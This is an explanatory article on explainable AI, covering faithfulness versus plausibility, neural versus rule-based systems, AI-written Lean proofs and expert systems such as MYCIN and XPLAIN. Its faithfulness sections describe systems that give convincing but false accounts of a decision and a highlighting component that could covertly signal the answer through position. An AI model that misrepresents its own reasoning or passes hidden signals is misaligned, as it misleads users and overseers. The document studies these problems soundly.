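# Explainability: What It Takes for an AI System to Explain Its Rationale, and How Explanations Are Evaluated

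## What it means for an AI system to explain its rationale

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. People need to know this when they have to act on the output, like a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, or live with it, like a bank customer whose loan application fails. Some laws also call for information about the reasoning behind certain decisions, including automated ones. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the American Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's data protection regulation as examples.

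### Models and written programs

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that takes an input and computes an output. For example, a model might take a photograph and output the label "cat", or take a loan application and output a refusal. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it computes the output from the input. A very small lending model might take an applicant's income and debts in thousands of dollars, multiply the income by 0.4 and the debts by −0.7, add the two results, and approve anyone whose total exceeds 10. An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 20 scores (0.4 × 50) − (0.7 × 20) = 6, so the bank refuses her the loan. The parameters here are 0.4, −0.7 and the threshold of 10, and changing any of them can change who gets a loan.

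A banker could have chosen the numbers in this toy example, but in machine learning a training procedure finds them. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) gives the standard picture of supervised learning, one important kind of machine learning. Developers collect examples that each pair an input with the correct answer, such as a photograph of an animal with the animal's name. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the recorded answers. The developers hold some examples back to check afterwards that the model also works on inputs it wasn't trained on.

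A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by parameters called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights. Developers design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge" (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. No programmer wrote a line that makes a language model choose one word over another when it summarises a financial document. An engineer can read every weight in the model and still not know why the summary came out as it did.

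### The rationale and the user's questions

A system's rationale is whatever led it to a given output. The word does not imply that the system deliberated or meant anything. An explanation describes that rationale to a person. The toy lending model's rationale is two multiplications, an addition and a comparison, and an explanation can state them in full. A neural network's full computation is far too long for anyone to follow, so any explanation short enough to follow leaves something out.

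Other authors draw these distinctions differently. Phillips and colleagues count any "evidence, support, or reasoning" related to a system's output or process as an explanation, and they include documentation of the design and training data under "process". Researchers on language processing often use "rationale" much more narrowly, for the words in a text that a system highlights as the basis for its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, advise against that usage, partly because the related word "rationalization" attributes a human intention to the selection of words.

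In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, set out the aim of the field in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*: new machine-learning systems would be able to "explain their rationale", describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. It was meant to help end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue.

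In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) listed six questions such a user would want answered: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Gunning was least sure about the last one, saying only that the user would "perhaps" get help with correcting mistakes.

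Not all of these questions are about a rationale. Someone could largely show when a system fails by tabulating its past error rates by type of case, without knowing how the system works. But no amount of past performance data can answer "Why did you do that?"

Some explanations say why one thing happened rather than another, and Räz shows that they depend on the comparison chosen. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than someone else (nobody else was there) or why the apple rather than another food (there was pie, but Adam is watching his diet). Similarly, a person refused a loan can ask why the model refused her, an open question that in principle covers the whole history leading to the refusal, or she can ask which applications close to hers would have succeeded. In the toy model, the second question has an exact answer: with the same income and debts of 14 instead of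 20, her score would be 20 − 9.8 = 10.2, and she would get the loan. Such a changed input is called a counterfactual. It is often what the applicant wants, though it leaves out most of what a full answer to the open question would include. Räz also resists the view that every explanation has to be a comparison, since one may well be able to answer the open question directly for a model with only a few variables.

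### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that this distinction should be central to how researchers judge explanations. Both terms were already in use, along with near-synonyms such as "fidelity" for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and many papers measured one property while appearing to discuss the other.

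Suppose the bank replaces its toy formula with a neural network, and the network turns down an applicant mainly because of her postcode. A separate program, trained on thousands of letters by human loan officers, writes to tell her that she was refused because her debts are high for her income. This explanation is false, but it is plausible because it resembles what loan officers write and her debts are in fact on the high side. She believes it and spends a year paying them down. When she applies again from the same address, the bank refuses her again.

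The separate letter-writer resembles a real method, a text generator trained on human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg use it as an example of a method whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They also describe what may be the worst case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

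Now suppose the bank instead sends the applicant a complete record of the computation, millions of lines long, with every weight and multiplication in order. The record is accurate, but she learns nothing from it.

Researchers disagree about whether that printout counts as an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that it does. One of their arguments uses a classic philosophical account, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If one of the laws is replaced with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it, the deduction is harder to follow but explains the event as well as before. On this view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand without making it less of an explanation, so neural networks are already explainable in this sense. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial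 Intelligence Program*, take the opposite view. Early AI systems could list their reasoning steps, but Gunning and Aha judge that merely summarising a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation for users. The philosophical argument seems sound, but it would let a bank meet a demand for explainability by posting its model's weights online, which is not what anyone making that demand wants.

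Phillips and colleagues avoid the dispute by assessing separately whether an explanation is accurate and whether it is meaningful to its intended audience. They accept that these two goals conflict. For example, a neuroscience professor describes a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague but leaves out most of that detail for an undergraduate, for whom the less complete version is better.

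A true explanation can be useless even when it is short. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, examine systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. On the usual definition, the highlighted words are a faithful explanation, since the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could classify the text first and signal the answer through the position of the highlighting, for instance the start of the text for a good review and the end for a bad one. The predictor could then use the position and ignore the words. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier the pattern of highlighting without the text. On film reviews it scored 69 for one system design and 54 for another, where guessing would score 50. They concede that this does not prove the predictors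 used the signal, but it does show that a reader who assumes a highlighted word's meaning mattered may be wrong, even when the highlighting is faithful. They conclude that an explanation has to be causally accurate and also convey its information in the way its reader expects.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they propose that researchers ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This is difficult to measure, and the existing tests rest on assumptions that are open to challenge.

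### One decision or the whole model, built in or added later

In the toy lending model, the parameters 0.4 and −0.7 describe how the model treats every applicant. The −14 that debts contributed to one applicant's score describes a single decision. Researchers call an account of the whole model a global explanation and an account of one decision, or of a small group of them, a local explanation. In a model this simple, the local explanation follows from the global one by arithmetic. In a neural network it may not, and inferring either one from the other is risky. For example, debts may matter most on average but have played no part in a particular refusal.

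Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are small or orderly enough for a person to read directly, and Phillips and colleagues describe such a model as itself the explanation. For other models, somebody adds an explanation afterwards, usually with separate software. This post-hoc explanation often requires no access to the model's internals. The software feeds the model chosen inputs, records the outputs, and infers what seems to affect them.

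A claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same evidence as any other claim. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that built-in explanations must be faithful and that only added ones need checking. Researchers had treated attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each word, as a built-in explanation of which words counted, until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that view. The highlighting systems are also built-in explainers, so they need checking too.

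### Why the model answered, and whether it was right

A faithful explanation can reveal that a model's answer has no sound basis. For example, a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays might diagnose a patient correctly because a stamp in the corner of the image marks it as coming from a hospital with many pneumonia cases. Citing the stamp accurately explains the model's answer but gives no reason to believe the diagnosis. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since either can be high while the other is low.

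A justification gives a reason why an answer is sound, and need not record how anyone reached it. A mathematical proof justifies a theorem without showing how its author came up with it. A user who can check the proof may need no other explanation. But a fluent justification from an AI system may harm a user who cannot check the answer independently, because it makes right and wrong answers look alike. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method must work as well on a model's mistakes as on its successes, so it should not be graded by how closely its explanations match the reasons people would give for the correct answer.

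In practice, people mix explanation with justification. Gunning's slides describe an explanation as something that "justifies" the system's recommendation to the user. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers about why they use explanation methods. Most of the motives fell under the heading "explain to justify", which covers winning users' trust, reassuring clients and complying with regulations. These are reasonable goals, but a plausible, false explanation can also achieve them, at least for a while.

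### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Seven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed thought the terms interchangeable. When interviewees distinguished them, they most often tied interpretability to a model's inner workings (ten people) and explainability to the reasons for its outputs (also ten). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead uses "explainable" for attempts to account for an opaque model through a second, approximate model or a ranking of its variables, and "interpretable" for a model that developers and domain experts can understand directly. Räz treats explainable AI as a part of interpretability. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation is something a person does to an explanation to get a more understandable one. Zhong (*GFGE*, October 2026) still found the terminology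 inconsistent.

So readers can learn little from a method's label about what the method delivers. Räz proposes the more informative practice of naming both what needs explaining and what is used to explain it. Most everyday methods use a trained model to explain one of its outputs, while others use the training procedure to explain the model's behaviour in general. This pairing also matters to people outside the laboratory. An applicant with no interest in how neural networks learn may want to know only why a bank refused her, but the answer may still lie in how the bank trained its model.

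## Theory-driven and data-driven systems

How easily anyone can explain an AI system's output depends heavily on where the system's behaviour came from. A theory-driven system, like the toy lending formula when a banker picks the numbers, computes its answers from rules or models that people wrote down. A data-driven system, like the neural network that replaced the formula, learned its behaviour from examples and stores it in numerical parameters. Many systems fall in between. For example, a statistician may choose the form of an equation and use a training procedure to find the numbers in it.

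### Two ways to get 21

Walid Saba's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (BLOG@CACM) illustrates the contrast with two imaginary agents that must each evaluate 3 * (5 + 2).

One agent is a program that contains definitions of addition and multiplication. Adding m to n means adding 1 to n, m times, and multiplying m by n means adding up m copies of n. The program starts from 2 and adds 1 five times to get 7, then computes 7 + 7 + 7 to get 21. Its trace, the record of the steps it carried out, can list each operation next to the definition behind it. The trace gives the user a faithful explanation because those steps produced the answer. It is also a justification, since the same definitions make 21 correct.

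The other agent is a neural network trained on many expressions paired with their values, without being given a definition of addition. Saba suggests picturing its memory as a "fuzzy" table that returns the answer to the most similar training example. This is a deliberate simplification (a later section describes how a real language model adds), but the network does leave a very different kind of record. It consists of the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input.

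The record of the network's computation is as complete as the program's trace. A reader could truthfully report that these numbers, multiplied and added in this order, gave 21, or that training had adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the recorded answers. Without further investigation, though, the reader could not report that the network added 5 and 2 first. One of the activations may stand for 7, but the record does not label it.

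If the network is a language model, it can also output the sentence "5 + 2 is 7, and three sevens are 21." The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether the network computed the answer that way.

### The argument from McCarthy and Saba

Saba thinks the network's trouble with explanation is a symptom of something worse, and traces the worry to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who spent his career on systems that reason in formal logic. In Saba's telling, McCarthy warned that people who build AI by empirical methods, such as neural networks, might succeed without understanding how their own systems work. Saba's argument goes further:

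1. To explain a process, an agent has to understand it.
2. To understand it, the agent needs an explicit model of the process, with symbols that can stand for any number. The written definition of addition works for every m and every n.
3. A neural network has no such model. Its computation consists of many small numerical features that mean nothing individually, and it handles a new input by its similarity to old ones.
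4. A network therefore cannot explain its answers, and it will fail on inputs unlike those in its training data.

Saba argues that a system cannot be highly capable if nobody knows how it works, but McCarthy's own writings allow for such a system. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy described the search for human-level AI as a race between approaches. He granted that a computerised evolutionary process might win, but complained that it would produce an "intelligent but incomprehensible result". He was more generous in a set of slides, writing that imitations of biology such as neural nets "should work eventually" and that a learning system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding", by which he meant scientists' understanding (McCarthy, 2004).

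### Where the argument fails

To explain its answer, the arithmetic program needs only an instruction to print each step. This complicates the popular view, also held by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues in *Explaining Explaining*, that a system must understand what it is doing before it can truly explain. If having written rules and printing them counts as understanding, then Saba's first two steps amount to the claim that systems with written rules have written rules. If understanding takes more than that, the program explains its answer without understanding.

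Human arithmetic also poses a problem for the argument. Most adults know 3 × 7 from memory, the same lookup that Saba ascribes to the network, yet they can explain why the answer is 21. Their explanation is a justification, because their rationale was that they remembered the answer. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson distinguishes being able to use a theory from having a true explanation of a phenomenon, and notes that a person may fully understand a wrong theory. Similarly, an agent could understand arithmetic perfectly and be wrong about how it got 21.

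The claim that networks cannot generalise could be tested more directly. Saba's evidence was that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time, could not solve a simple sliding-tile puzzle. Language models also misread a sentence that used "Barcelona" to mean a city, its football team and its voters at once, and concluded that the geographical location had won the match. Saba inferred that such systems, however large, would "never" manage the reasoning needed for planning and problem solving.

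OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, so no training example contained the answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result and the controversy around it.

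A defender of Saba could reply that a system that writes out proofs is manipulating symbols. If so, training on data can produce symbolic reasoning, which Saba denied. The proof does not show which premise was false. Training may build something inside the network that works like a general rule, or reasoning may need no such rule. Either way, a system can solve hard new problems while nobody can explain how it did so, much as McCarthy expected.

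### Parameters without labels

Saba's argument is partly right, because learned parameters do not come labelled with human concepts. In a hand-written lending program, the variable called "debts" holds the applicant's debts because a programmer put them there. Training a network determines what each internal number responds to, but produces no record of what that is.

Thompson gives an example from hearing research. To find out what a brain region responds to, scientists traditionally built several models by hand, such as one based on the timing of a sound, one on its frequencies and one on both, and checked which best predicted the recorded brain activity. A network trained to classify natural sounds can predict the activity better than any of these models. But the scientists did not design the network's features and do not know in advance what they represent, so a critic can object that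 the network is a second system nobody understands, in addition to the brain.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, calls such a network a "mathematical glass box" because anyone can follow the computation, but doing so does not show what each part contributes to the output. Zerilli contrasts this with simple linear formulas, which a person can take in all at once, and with long lists of rules, which a person can at least inspect piece by piece. How easily people can understand a system therefore depends on its size as well as its origin, and a theory-driven system with a hundred thousand rules would be hard to understand. Zerilli's table of systems puts human beings in the same row as neural networks.

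Even if nobody has labeled what a network's activations stand for, researchers can try to find out by experiment, though they may not succeed. Thompson expects networks to become more intelligible as tools for studying them improve. Saba argues that once a network has broken its input into tiny features, no one can ever describe the output in terms of the original parts, but this doesn't follow from the missing labels.

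### A complete justification can leave the rationale unknown

For the arithmetic program, one trace serves as both rationale and justification. AI-written mathematics shows how far apart the two can be.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Under the classic rule, which Nesterov (2026) gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, B can be added to the list if A and "A implies B" are already on it. Because the rule is mechanical, software can check such a proof without understanding the subject. The program mathematicians use most for this is Lean.

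Few human decisions have had a justification as thorough as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The day after its release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact wording, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

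Yet hardly anyone can read the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge made it with Anthropic's model Claude and published no accompanying paper, which would have run to about 60,000 pages. The 17 million lines don't record how Claude arrived at them, why it took this approach or how many others it abandoned, and the checkers would accept the same file however it was produced.

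Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much an unreadable proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and give people insight. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, which machine checking can strengthen. This dispute is about the proof itself, so a readable proof would largely settle it. If someone condensed the code to fifty readable pages, mathematicians would learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they still would not know how Claude found the proof.

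A Lean check also covers only the statement in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such checks, shows how easily that statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious way of writing the theorem in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but if a mistake made the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem, Lean would accept a valid proof of the easier statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For around 38 of those results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

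Such checks cannot help the refused loan applicant, because no one has formally specified what makes a lending decision correct.

### The case for learning from data

Before AI could write formal proofs, people wrote them slowly by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts overstate how much the AI achieved, since its code is often padded. Another AI-written proof shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Even so, using AI saves an enormous amount of labour.

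Mathematics is also the field best suited to explicit rules, because its terms have exact definitions. Elsewhere, hand-built systems tended to be brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their designers hadn't planned for. McCarthy's explanation was that someone who builds a formal theory has to decide beforehand which facts matter, but in everyday problems there is no fixed limit on which facts could matter.

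McCarthy's example was an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. No examiner could list in advance all the knowledge needed to mark the replies. McCarthy still thought that logic had produced the best results so far. He also admitted that his 1959 plan for giving a program written advice on how to search for solutions had made no progress in almost 40 years.

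Zerilli observes that for many tasks nobody can write a straightforward sequence of if-then rules, and that a system that learns from examples may do better at them. Even Saba concedes that learning may be the only suitable method for recognising images. If developers insist on written rules for such a task, the resulting system may not work well enough to be worth explaining.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a similar divide between two cultures in statistics. The larger, which he estimated at 98 per cent of statisticians, assumed an equation for how the data were produced and then estimated its parameters. The other 2 per cent, with whom Breiman sided, treated the process that produced the data as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well, including neural networks.

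One of his reasons bears on explanation. He wrote that when statisticians draw conclusions from an equation they have fitted, the conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He described a study of pay at a university that fitted a linear equation to salaries, using gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the study had not established that a linear equation suited the data. An explanation can faithfully describe how that equation calculates a salary and may still be wrong about why the university pays what it does.

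### Hybrid systems

A system can also combine the two approaches. In one of Breiman's projects, the goal was to detect whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its molecular fragments. The project team wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on what they knew about the signs of chlorine, and a training procedure used thousands of known compounds to choose which questions to ask and in what order. The resulting system was right about 95 per cent of the time. Its parameters came from data, but each step had a meaning from the start because people had written the questions.

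A learned model can write a proof in Lean, and a checker built on explicit rules of logic then accepts or rejects it. The check gives users a reason to trust the answer but no information about the model.

Nirenburg and colleagues build agents that reason with a hand-made knowledge base and use learned components for perception and movement. In their demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The ground vehicle's software translates the request into a formal representation and retrieves a plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires knowing what the object is, what it looks like and where someone last saw it. Danny has supplied only the first, so the vehicle asks him for the other two. Panels on the screen display this reasoning in English as it happens, including the actual reason the vehicle asks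 where he last saw the keys.

The demonstration takes place in an apartment that the designers had already divided into search zones, so it avoids the open-ended situations that McCarthy thought made hand-built systems brittle. The panels also leave out the learned components, such as whatever controls the robots' movements. Nirenburg and colleagues accept this because, they argue, nobody needs a robot to explain how it keeps its balance. Perception is harder to leave out because the robots' reasoning starts from the output of learned components. If those components mistake a bottle opener for the keys, the panel will correctly show that the robot announced the keys because it had detected them, but Danny will have no way to find out why it misidentified the bottle opener.

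## How rule-based systems explain their conclusions

The idea of displaying a hand-built system's reasoning in English came out of work in the 1970s on expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from human specialists. A famous early one is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. Its developers expected doctors to refuse advice without reasons. They later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project.

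### A chain of rules

Each MYCIN rule has conditions and a conclusion. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

MYCIN works backwards from the question it has to answer, a method known as backward chaining. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example from a consultation about bacteria in a patient's blood:

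1. MYCIN's goal is to identify the organism. One of the rules for doing this, Rule 3, compares the organism with known members of its category, so MYCIN first has to find the category.
2. Rule 37 can supply one. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.
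3. MYCIN has already established the first three of these conditions. It has no rule for working out where the patient caught the infection, so it asks the doctor. This is the fifteenth question of the consultation.

If the doctor answers that the patient caught the infection elsewhere, Rule 37 yields a category, and MYCIN goes back to Rule 3 to look for a match.

### WHY and HOW

The doctor can also type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and an English version of Rule 37 that separates the conditions it has established from the one it is asking about. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level. It explains that it needs the category to identify the organism, and displays Rule 3.

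The HOW command works in the other direction, letting the doctor pick any condition on the screen and ask how MYCIN established it. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it lives only without it. For the staining result, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

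MYCIN takes these answers from its trace, which is stored as a tree of goals. For each goal, the trace lists the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, and why any of those rules failed. The WHY command moves up the tree, and the HOW command moves down it. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) describes such explanations as an easy by-product of backward chaining, because the program has to keep track of its unfinished goals anyway. The WHY command grew out of a debugging tool that showed programmers the current rule in computer code.

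Every MYCIN rule uses components from a standard set of about 60. The developers wrote a short English template for each component, and MYCIN translates a rule into English by filling in the blanks from the rule itself. Anyone who adds a rule made of standard components doesn't have to write an English version of it.

Because the trace includes failures, MYCIN can also answer some questions about why it did not reach a conclusion. In one consultation, a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN replied that only Rule 33 could have led to that conclusion, and that Rule 33 requires a round organism, whereas this one was rod-shaped. Gilbert points out that such questions are generally hard, because something can fail to happen for an unlimited number of reasons and a system has to work out which are relevant. MYCIN avoids this difficulty by considering only its existing rules.

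### The reasons that rules leave out

MYCIN's explanations are faithful, but they don't include the reasons behind its rules. This became obvious when William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, used the rules to teach medical students. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN doesn't need this information to follow the rule and doesn't contain it, so a student who asks for the reason can only get the rule again.

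Some of MYCIN's behaviour has no medical reason. It may ask whether a patient is an alcoholic before it asks about steroids only because the alcoholism rule has a lower number. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules are numbered in the order people entered them. A medical teacher could easily think of a good reason to ask about alcoholism first. That reason might justify the order of the questions, but it would not explain why MYCIN asked them in that order.

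Getting the missing reasons from experts is also difficult. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. A reason can also help students even if it is false. For example, teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria as eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid.

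### Three ways to explain a dose

William Swartout worked on the same problem with MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommends doses of the heart drug digitalis. An effective dose is not far below a poisonous one. The program lowers the dose for patients who are likely to be unusually sensitive to the drug, for instance because they have too much calcium in their blood. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) considers three ways for such a program to explain itself.

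**Stored text.** In the simplest method, a programmer writes an English explanation of each part of the program, and the computer displays it on request. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes a 1972 program for disorders of the body's salts and acids that did this. The programmer has to anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. A worse problem is that the text can stop matching the program. Suppose the stored text says that the Advisor lowers the dose when the calcium level is above 10. If someone later changes the threshold in the code to 11 but forgets to update the text, a doctor whose patient has a level of 10.5 will read that the program lowered the dose when it didn't.

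The Advisor instead generated its explanations by translating its own code. Its explanation of the calcium check reads roughly as follows: if the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets the reduction factor for calcium to 0.75 and adds high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise, it sets the factor to 1.00, meaning no reduction, and removes high calcium from the list. If a programmer changes the threshold, the explanation changes too.

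The Advisor also kept a trace, so it could report what it had done for a particular patient. In one report, for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, four steps follow from the diagnosis. Three of them only update lists, which is part of what the program did but is of no medical interest. The other sets a reduction factor to 0.67, and the doctor has to infer from this that the program is about to lower the dose.

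Like MYCIN, the Advisor could not give the reasons behind its steps. When a user asked why it wanted the calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply did not connect calcium with any danger from digitalis. Swartout compares the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used the medical reasons when they wrote the code, but the program did not need those reasons to run.

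Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. Swartout (1983) describes the resulting system, XPLAIN, which re-created major portions of the Advisor. XPLAIN starts from two bodies of knowledge that people wrote.

The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, high calcium, low potassium and extra digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The model does not include what to do about this risk.

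The domain principles contain the methods. One principle, which applies to any drug, is to check the patient for any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the finding is present.

XPLAIN's program writer searches the domain model for findings that fit this principle. It finds two, high calcium and low potassium, and creates a separate instruction for each. The calcium instruction, for example, is to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high and maintain it otherwise. The program writer then breaks these instructions into smaller ones until it reaches basic operations like multiplication. As it works, it saves the whole tree of goals and the medical facts it matched at each point.

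When the finished program requests a potassium level and the user asks why, XPLAIN looks up the principle that put this step in the program and translates the matching facts into English. The user learns that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's pacemaking, which may bring on fibrillation, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer, saying that the case is similar to potassium. XPLAIN leaves out the list-keeping steps because its developers labelled them in the principles.

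The medical reason in this explanation is both a justification and part of the rationale. If someone deleted the link between calcium and the heart's pacemaking from the domain model and regenerated the program, the calcium check would disappear. Stored text could contain the same sentence about calcium, but deleting that sentence would not affect the dose.

People wrote XPLAIN's principles and causal facts, and the system has no deeper justification for either. When a calculation needs numerical weights, XPLAIN prompts the developer for them. It can therefore explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose, but nothing in its causal model explains why the factor should be 0.75 rather than 0.8.

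Writing down the causes may still improve a program's medical knowledge. The old Advisor treated thyroid problems and advanced age as factors that increase patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout later concluded that they mainly slow the kidneys, so the drug stays in the body longer. A translation of the old code would have repeated the misclassification.

### Nine requirements

Swartout and others went on to develop the Explainable Expert Systems framework (EES), a set of tools for building expert systems that also derives the program from general principles and records the derivation. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew on this work and on studies of how people explain things to list nine requirements:

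- **Fidelity:** the explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning.
- **Knowledge from multiple sources:** the system can draw on definitions, facts about the field, problem-solving methods and a record of the current case.
- **Naturalness:** explanations are coherent and follow the patterns that people use.
- **Responsiveness:** the system can answer follow-up questions and try again if the user is not satisfied.
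- **Flexibility:** it has more than one way to answer a given question.
- **Sensitivity:** its answers take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the conversation so far.
- **Extensibility:** developers can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering.
- **Portability:** the explanation software also works for expert systems in other fields.
- **Adaptive capabilities:** the system improves its explanations through experience with users.

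Of the nine criteria, only fidelity, or faithfulness, is about whether the explanation is true. The others concern how well it serves the user or how easily developers can build and reuse the software. Later lists of criteria for comparing AI techniques mix these considerations similarly.

To ensure fidelity, Moore and Paris require a system to produce its text "directly from the same knowledge sources used for problem solving". They reject stored text because nobody can guarantee that it will still match the program after the program changes. A user cannot tell from an explanation whether the system meets this requirement, because stored and generated text may be identical when the system is installed.

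To explain a conclusion, the system needs the same knowledge it used to reach it, but it also needs the record of the case, which Moore and Paris list under multiple sources. A medical program may know twenty true facts about calcium and have used only one of them for this patient, and an explanation built from the other nineteen would be misleading. Even with that record, the translation depends on the names the programmer chose. If the programmer stored the potassium level in a variable called "calcium", every explanation that used the variable would repeat the mistake.

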